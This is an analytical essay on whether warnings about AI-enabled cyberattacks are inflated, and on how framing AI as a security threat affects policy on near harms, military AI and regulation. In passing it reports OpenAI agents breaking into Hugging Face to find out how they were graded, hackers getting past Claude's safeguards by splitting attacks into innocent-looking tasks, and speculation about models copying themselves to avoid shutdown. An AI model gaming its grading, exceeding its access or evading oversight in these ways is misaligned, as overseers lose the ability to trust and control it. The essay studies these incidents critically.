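Brito and Watkins accepted one case as solid, that of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in June 2010. It had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, and specialists could analyse its code. They thought it showed that such weapons were possible, but not how likely anyone was to use one against a power grid. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for several hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers spread through a Ukrainian accounting program, caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion.

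Brito and Watkins were right about the evidence available in 2010, but a reader who concluded that hackers would leave power grids alone would have been wrong within five years. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), rejected their conclusions at the time. Still, no cyberattack since has come close to killing the thousands that Clarke and Knake described.

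The political scientist Thomas Rid objected to calling cyberattacks "war". In his view, an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end and have a political purpose. He argued that no cyberattack had met all three conditions and that none was likely to. Even if he is right, theft and sabotage can do a great deal of harm without being war, as when ransomware closes hospitals.

In early 2025, in RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, Tom Johansmeyer compared the alarm about AI to the earlier alarm about cyber war. He traces the earlier alarm to two RAND analysts who announced in 1993 that cyber war was coming, and he thinks AI is following the same path, with officials treating it as a security threat before they have evidence. He fears that governments will turn to deterrence and escalate conflicts needlessly, and that imagined disasters will draw attention away from real problems. He also argues that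 writing about AI and hacking relies on words like "could" and "may", which he takes as a sign of weak analysis. But forecasts need such words to be honest about uncertainty, and Johansmeyer uses one himself when he warns that securitising AI too early "could even lead to unnecessary escalation".

The parallel is strongest for scenarios that go from a skill to a catastrophe without explaining the steps between, and weaker for claims about the skill itself. In 2010 the supposed weapons belonged to foreign governments, so the public had to take officials' word for them, whereas AISI can test a model directly. The likely attackers are different too. Erik Gartzke, another political scientist whom Johansmeyer quotes, argued that a foreign power would start a cyber war only if it was ready to face America's conventional forces. Even if that deters governments, it won't deter a ransomware gang with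 an open-weight model.

### A botnet across "the entire internet"

The warning Sabin asked about is a good test of the comparison. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might build a lasting botnet (a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely) across "the entire internet" and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He appeared to be extrapolating from the Hugging Face hack, in which the agents involved were taking a hacking test with their safety filters switched off.

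Johnson reported that Ciaran Martin said Amodei's botnet scenario was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. Numa Dhamani of iVerify asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Her question matters because huge botnets are not new. Brito and Watkins cite experts' estimates from 2007 and 2008 that at least a quarter of all personal computers were part of botnets, and the internet kept working.

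Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, pointed to the cost of running a swarm of AI agents, which needs models and computing power, whereas an ordinary botnet costs its owner very little. A commercial provider can cut the agents off, and attackers who use open models have to pay for the computing themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy results cost $168, so breaking into a million networks would cost roughly $168 million. At 15.4 hours per network, finishing within a month would take about 21,000 agents working without a break. A provider ought to notice activity on that scale, and few gangs could afford it.

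A state could afford it, though, and attackers wouldn't need to enter every network separately. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. NotPetya spread in a similar way without AI.

Some sceptics also overreached. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, a former GCHQ specialist, replied that there was "a zero chance" of this with Anthropic's best models, which need machines found almost only in data centres. That hardware requirement rules out a copy on someone's laptop, but not one in another company's data centre.

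Amodei's deadline falls between mid-March and mid-September 2027, so nobody can score the forecast yet.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the fullest sceptical position, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that the harm from AI depends more on how people deploy it and the defences it meets than on what a model can do. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

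Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, in email filters, browsers and operating systems, and in checks on orders of biological materials. A phishing campaign, for example, consists of tasks such as reading public profiles and writing a persuasive email, none of which is malicious by itself. Only the attacker knows the whole plan, and the request for the email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so rules strict enough to stop the fraud would also stop the marketing. The 2025 espionage campaign supports their argument, since the hackers got past Claude's training partly by dividing each attack into small, innocent-looking jobs.

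Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they explain that this reasoning doesn't apply to misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. They think the risk of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

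Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a tool for finding software flaws, which Anthropic had compared to Mythos. Fuzzers have worked on a superhuman scale for years and anyone could download them, yet they helped defenders in the end. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier changes were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They oppose strict limits on releasing models, which they think would gain only a few months, and would rather pay for better defences in places like schools, hospitals and power grids.

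Slow adoption also weakens this argument, because it slows defenders too. An attacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital first has to find the money, test the change and train its staff. In September, Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, Alexander Martin reported in The Record. If open models catch up with the frontier in four to seven months and a hospital takes two years to replace an old system, the hospital could be exposed for about a year and a half. Harm may well depend on defences, but that doesn't reduce the risk to organisations whose defences are poor.

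### What its authors said about 2026

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI that acts against its makers' or users' intentions, by far the most speculative risk they discussed. They meant that further research might show that the risk is actually zero. For example, astronomers once gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but more measurements ruled out an impact.

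In one of the incidents of summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) then admitted, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still testing a model, and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now think agents might soon make widespread attacks possible, and that this justifies urgent action.

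The admission about precautions weakens their position most, because their theory relies on defences that someone has to put in place. They still see the incidents mainly as security failures, and think known methods would have prevented the failures at Hugging Face. They also argue that the incidents support their view that danger grows gradually, because the agents' behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That argument is fair but limited, since agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the record.

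The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, rejects the framework more completely. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread, and that companies can rely on controlling AI systems without also giving them the right goals. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until" the pattern breaks in some way, such as through AI that improves itself. Unless he defines such a break, that exception could excuse almost any failed prediction. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards self-improvement, which could make the exception testable.

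### What a motive proves

If a company would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. Suppose that before any warning there is a chance *d* that a danger is real. The company warns with probability *w* if it is real and *f* if it isn't. After a warning, the chance that the danger is real is

$$\frac{d\,w}{d\,w + (1-d)\,f}$$

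Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and a company would warn of it 90% of the time if it were. If the company also warns 10% of the time when there is no danger, its warning raises the chance that the danger is real from 20% to 69%. If it warns 60% of the time when there is no danger, its warning raises the chance only to 27%, and if it warns 90% of the time either way, the chance stays at 20%. A motive to exaggerate is therefore a reason to ignore the speaker and look for other evidence. The same applies to sceptics with something to sell or a policy to defend. Brito and Watkins, for example, were arguing against new internet regulation and worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours free markets.

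Forecasts of AI threats have been wrong in both directions. AISI at first underestimated how fast models were improving at hacking, and the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely shortly before models came close to them. Forecasters overestimated the threat from election fakes and from novices in the laboratory, and some bioterrorism experts were complaining of exaggeration twenty years ago. The underestimates are mostly about what models can do, and the overestimates are mostly about what people will do with them. Profit or ambition could explain some of the overestimates, but can't easily explain the underestimates.

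### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos found "will never again be available to attackers". If nobody exploits them, that doesn't show they were harmless.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who predicted it can always say their warning prevented it. One way to check is to compare those who acted on the warning with those who didn't. Suppose officials warn 1,000 hospitals about a security flaw and half of them fix it. If attackers then use the flaw against 2% of the hospitals that didn't fix it and none of those that did, the warning was sound, even though 99% of all the hospitals had no trouble. If attackers use it against neither group, the repairs can't explain the lack of attacks. The comparison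 isn't perfect, because hospitals that act quickly are probably better run in other ways, and attackers may give up on a flaw once many targets have fixed it.

Forecasters can make the excuse harder to abuse by saying in advance what should happen to those who ignore them. Few do.

### Telling a sound warning from an inflated one

A warning is much easier to judge if it includes a baseline (what would happen without AI), a date, a measurable outcome and evidence that others can inspect. The table applies these tests to four warnings and, for comparison, to AISI's measured trend.

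| Claim | Baseline | Date | Measurable outcome | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and Knake, 2010: a cyberattack could kill thousands | No | "Today" | Yes | Little that bears on the claim |
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026: AI will transform attack and defence | No | "Months" | No | None cited |
| Amodei, September 2026: agents could take over the internet | No | 6–12 months | Partly: a damage figure, but no meaning for "take over" | Partly: investigations of the Hugging Face hack |
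| NCSC, November 2026: AI-powered ransomware will hit infrastructure | No | "By 2028" | Mostly | Judgement only |
| AISI: the length of cyber tasks models complete doubles every 4.7 months | Earlier models | Each new model tests it | Yes | Mostly |

None of the four warnings gives a baseline for harm without AI, so even if they came true, they wouldn't show how much harm AI had added. AISI's trend is the most precise of the four because it tracks ability in tests, which is easier to measure than what criminals do, but it doesn't predict how much damage AI will cause.

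To meet all four tests, Amodei could have forecast, for example, that by September 2027 AI agents would control ten million devices for a month without human direction. He would also have had to compare this with the largest botnets people have run without AI, and publish the results he based the forecast on. The forecast would have sounded less frightening, but his critics could have disputed a specific claim.

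These tests show whether people can check a warning, not whether it is true. A precise warning may still be exaggerated, and some sound warnings are vague because their evidence would help an attacker. The tests also work badly for rare catastrophes such as biological attacks, since a decade without an attack can't confirm or refute a low estimate of the risk. It is better to ask for forecasts about an earlier step, such as how many novices would finish the core tasks if Hong and colleagues repeated their laboratory trial with 2026 models.

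## Does the security framing crowd out nearer harms?

Treating AI as a security threat has probably not made the public care less about the harms AI already causes, and there is little evidence in budgets that it has taken much money from work on those harms. But it has narrowed the official remit of Britain's testing institute, and it can itself cause harm by making decisions secret and increasing rivalry between states.

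Critics often use "distraction" for three different complaints, which need different evidence. One is that warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about fraud or bias, which an experiment can test. Another is that governments have moved effort away from such harms, which can be checked against their budgets and remits. The third is that the security framing itself does damage, and to show that, critics have to find decisions it made worse.

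### How large are the nearer harms?

Nobody has a reliable total for AI-assisted fraud, because victims seldom learn whether AI wrote the message or cloned the voice. Single cases can be very large, as when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million in early 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues.

There is more evidence about sexual deepfakes. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that Grok had produced over 3 million sexualised images, and that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented this. A test for such images would have been easy to design. But AISI cannot make a company act on its findings, so a test would have helped only if the company had chosen to act on the results.

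The worst known cases of discrimination involve software that is older and simpler than chatbots. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because it used a risk-scoring model that counted foreign nationality against applicants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that job applicants over 40 could jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software had discriminated against them. Workday denies the claim.

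American families have also sued OpenAI and Character.AI after teenagers died by suicide, alleging that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Lawsuits are a poor way to count harm because most victims never sue.

All these harms reach people one at a time, unlike a pandemic or a blackout. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recall how Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, distinguished individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying from something, while societal risk is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. In a country of 10 million people, for example, one danger might kill ten people every year while another has a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing a million. Each resident is equally likely to die of either,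 but only the rare one could bring down the state, so a security ministry will care more about it. Starr thought that armies and autocracies give such catastrophes too much weight, and that democracies weigh both kinds of risk.

### Do warnings of catastrophe change what people worry about?

*Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a dispute over whether talk of AI overpowering humanity distracts from bias, lost jobs and environmental damage. Some people think it does, while others think the two concerns can coexist.

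In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society or praised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

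Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result from a campaigner's perspective. They argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, whereas people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Someone who only wanted to draw attention to AI risks would therefore do better to talk about the nearer ones.

A LessWrong post, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, took Hoes and Gilardi's result to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is fair as a statement about readers' opinions, but it doesn't settle what governments do. Ministers have to divide a limited budget between dangers, even if people rate them all as serious. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage, and they concerned extinction, while most official warnings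 are about hackers and terrorists. Those threats sound more like ordinary crime, so they might compete more directly with fraud for people's attention.

### What the institutes dropped and kept

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the Technology Secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a Commons committee that it would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". But two nearer harms, fraud and child sexual abuse, stayed in its remit alongside weapons and cyberattacks. They probably became more prominent, because the institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

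It is less clear how much the institute gave up. Kyle said in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had previously committed to tackling a range of such harms through its institute. Both could be right, since the institute may have promised work on bias and done little of it.

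Both sides also cited the International AI Safety Report. Critics quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* pointed to the report's finding that AI already causes harm through bias and discrimination. Kyle pointed to its warning that models might become dangerous without any malicious user.

Kyle promised that his own department would deal with bias through a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. In July 2026 the government scrapped that department, though the institute's place in government was secure. *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (MLex, 2026) reports that AI policy and relations with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes pressure on ministers to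 clarify their funding and strategy.

The US government dropped fairness from its AI institute's priorities before it renamed the institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'* reports that a new agreement for scientists who worked with the institute no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. The agreement also left out tools for tracing where content came from and labelling AI-made material. A government mainly worried about security would have kept those tools, since they can help expose foreign propaganda.

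The Justice Department has also joined a lawsuit by xAI, which makes Grok, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The administration opposed much of the work on fairness anyway, so a focus on security wasn't needed to displace it in Washington.

### Where the money went

American budgets also give little support to the idea that security testing has left other work short of money. In a letter asking for more funding, US House members (2026) wrote that Congress had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement. The testing centre received $10 million, or 18%, of the AI money. The other $45 million covers far more than fairness, so these figures can't show whether funding for work on bias rose or fell.

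The government has at times cut security testing too. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST staff expected the dismissal of all probationary employees, which would gut the institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that by July 2026 the centre had about $15 million for the year, including part of a loan. A proposed bill would raise its funding to $20 million.

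Crowding out is more plausible in Britain, where the institute is far better funded. But a large security budget doesn't prove that security took money from work on nearer harms, because the Treasury might otherwise have spent it on roads or defence. Nobody has shown that any of it would have gone to, say, enforcing discrimination law.

### Does the framing lower safety standards for military AI?

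Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, make the fullest case that security talk does direct harm. They argue that stories about an arms race with China and AI ending humanity have helped companies lower safety standards for military AI.

In their account, a society has to decide how much risk it will accept before engineers can call anything safe. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then set a target for each safety system. The strictest of four standard grades allows a system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while the loosest allows up to one failure in ten. A "safety case" is an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system meets its target in a particular use.

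Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term without the numbers. For example, a company may promise to show that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but not define that phrase or give an acceptable failure rate. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to using general tests to justify military uses. An aviation regulator certifies a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas a high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model can help choose targets.

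Their gravest examples come from Gaza. Israeli forces used general-purpose AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although these models are less accurate in Arabic. Another algorithm used data from phone masts to estimate how many civilians an attack might affect. Its estimates missed people whose phones were off and children without phones. In the US, the Defense Department's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models. A unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" replaced it.

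The criticism of the tests is sound. A model's success on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, gives an officer no reason to trust its translation of an intercepted call. The causal claim is weaker, since armies at war have often rushed new equipment into use, and Khlaaf and Myers West don't show that warnings about extinction led Israeli commanders to rely on AI. Their dismissal of dangerous capabilities as speculative is also harder to defend now that models under test have broken into real organisations.

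AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* makes a similar charge against Britain, treating the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards military use of AI. Kyle's letter describes the partnership as a way to assess what advanced models can do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. That is closer to checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon than to providing AI for the armed forces to use.

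### National security or human security?

The late political scientist Nathan Sears thought that framing a shared danger as a national threat could make it worse. In a dissertation on why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity, he compared attempts to control atomic energy in 1942–1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1968–1972 and AI since 2014. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract. He argued that the great powers have room to agree on restraint if governments see humanity as under threat, but that if each sees its own nation as under threat, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

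A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a country's leaders think falling behind a rival would cost them *B*, that a disaster would cost them *L*, and that racing adds *r* to the chance of a disaster. They race if

$$B > r \times L$$

| How leaders see AI (invented figures) | *B* | *L* | *r* | *r* × *L* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is the main danger | 50 | 100 | 10% | 10 | Race |
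| A disaster for humanity is the main danger | 50 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | Hold back |
| The same, but a lead would buy time to make AI safe | 50 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | Race |

Sears's argument is about the change from the top row to the middle row. The bottom row gives the usual reply of people who want their country to stay ahead. They may care just as much about humanity, but they think racing adds less danger, so a change of framing alone wouldn't persuade them.

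Sears's cases suggest that national framing hinders cooperation, but rivalry could cause both the framing and the failure to cooperate. Washington and Moscow had many reasons to distrust each other in 1946, however their officials described the threat. The biological weapons treaty is also a doubtful success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that the alternative has dangers too. Somebody has to decide what "humanity" needs, and powerful states might present their own interests as everyone's. Because a risk can be distant and uncertain, governments could also justify almost unlimited precautions against it, including global surveillance.

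The two framings also overlap, since no nation would survive the end of humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025) makes this point about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*. A government could therefore seek an AI treaty for purely national reasons.

### Do restrictions favour large firms?

Another charge is that security rules protect the biggest AI companies from competition. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" when rules end up serving the firms they are supposed to restrain. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht argues that leading developers could use close ties with government to keep competitors out, because a start-up would have much more trouble displacing an established defence contractor than an ordinary software company.

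Fixed costs have a similar effect. A $2 million security review takes 0.02% of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% at one with $10 million. Rules that apply only above a high level of capability would spare most small firms, though not a small developer of a powerful open-weight model. A rule that favours large firms can still be worth having, as nuclear safety rules are.

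On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, a large AI firm, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the requirement unprecedented. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June after the company added safeguards.

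This doesn't look like a rule Anthropic wrote for its own benefit, but the way it ended partly supports the critics. Transformer reports that the Treasury Secretary and the president's chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. A start-up without White House allies might have waited much longer than 18 days. While the controls were in force, the department also allowed release to chosen "trusted partners", which is likely to suit established organisations better than new ones.

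Officials also faced few checks. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review the controls, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. The American testing centre had apparently tested the models days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision.

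### How far have governments gone?

Leicht also doubted that governments were turning AI into a security matter as quickly as people claimed. In March 2025 he noted that AI contracts were a tiny part of American defence spending. President Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. Private investors were already paying for AI development, and Trump's allies in the technology industry wanted the state to keep out. Leicht feared that confident predictions would be self-fulfilling, because companies, campaigners and officials would adapt to the change before it happened. But he accepted that an outside shock could change the government's mind.

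The alarm over Mythos in April 2026 was arguably such a shock. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber security agency to create a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The title of McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes the change.

The political resistance that Leicht described was also real. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that Trump rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. BGR calls the final order "scaled-back", but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical. The order left testing voluntary. It also disclaimed any power to require licences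 for AI models, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* points out. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used other powers to demand that Anthropic obtain export licences.

Leicht was therefore right about the position in early 2025 and about who would resist, but change has come faster than he expected. His warning that security framing would shut out independent experts has held up well. The June order classified the government's hacking tests, and the testing centre stopped publishing its assessments that month. He also expected the change to be irreversible. The export controls lasted only 18 days, which counts against that prediction, but the secrecy has lasted longer.

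### What security agencies add

Security agencies can learn things about AI that a consumer regulator or a university usually can't. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on their latest models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found. But AISI can't compel companies to hand over a model, so this access depends on their cooperation.

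Even on strict security grounds, too much secrecy can leave people less safe, because it can keep findings from the people who need them. Republican Senator Ted Budd praises the NSA's expertise but asks the White House to let CAISI, the testing centre, publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He points out that the centre's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

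Some defences protect against both security threats and nearer harms. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. A cyberattack on such systems is a security problem, but it also harms a pensioner who can't reach an online service because of it. Better checks on large payments would likewise stop fraudsters who use cloned voices, whether they work for themselves or for North Korea.

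The overlap is much smaller for discrimination and for chatbots that harm their users, because these cases usually have no attacker. Hiring software that rejects older applicants may be working as its owner set it up, and a chatbot can give a distressed teenager dangerous advice without anyone hacking it. Patching security flaws would not help the applicants or the teenager. They need a regulator or a court that can examine the software and order the company to change it.
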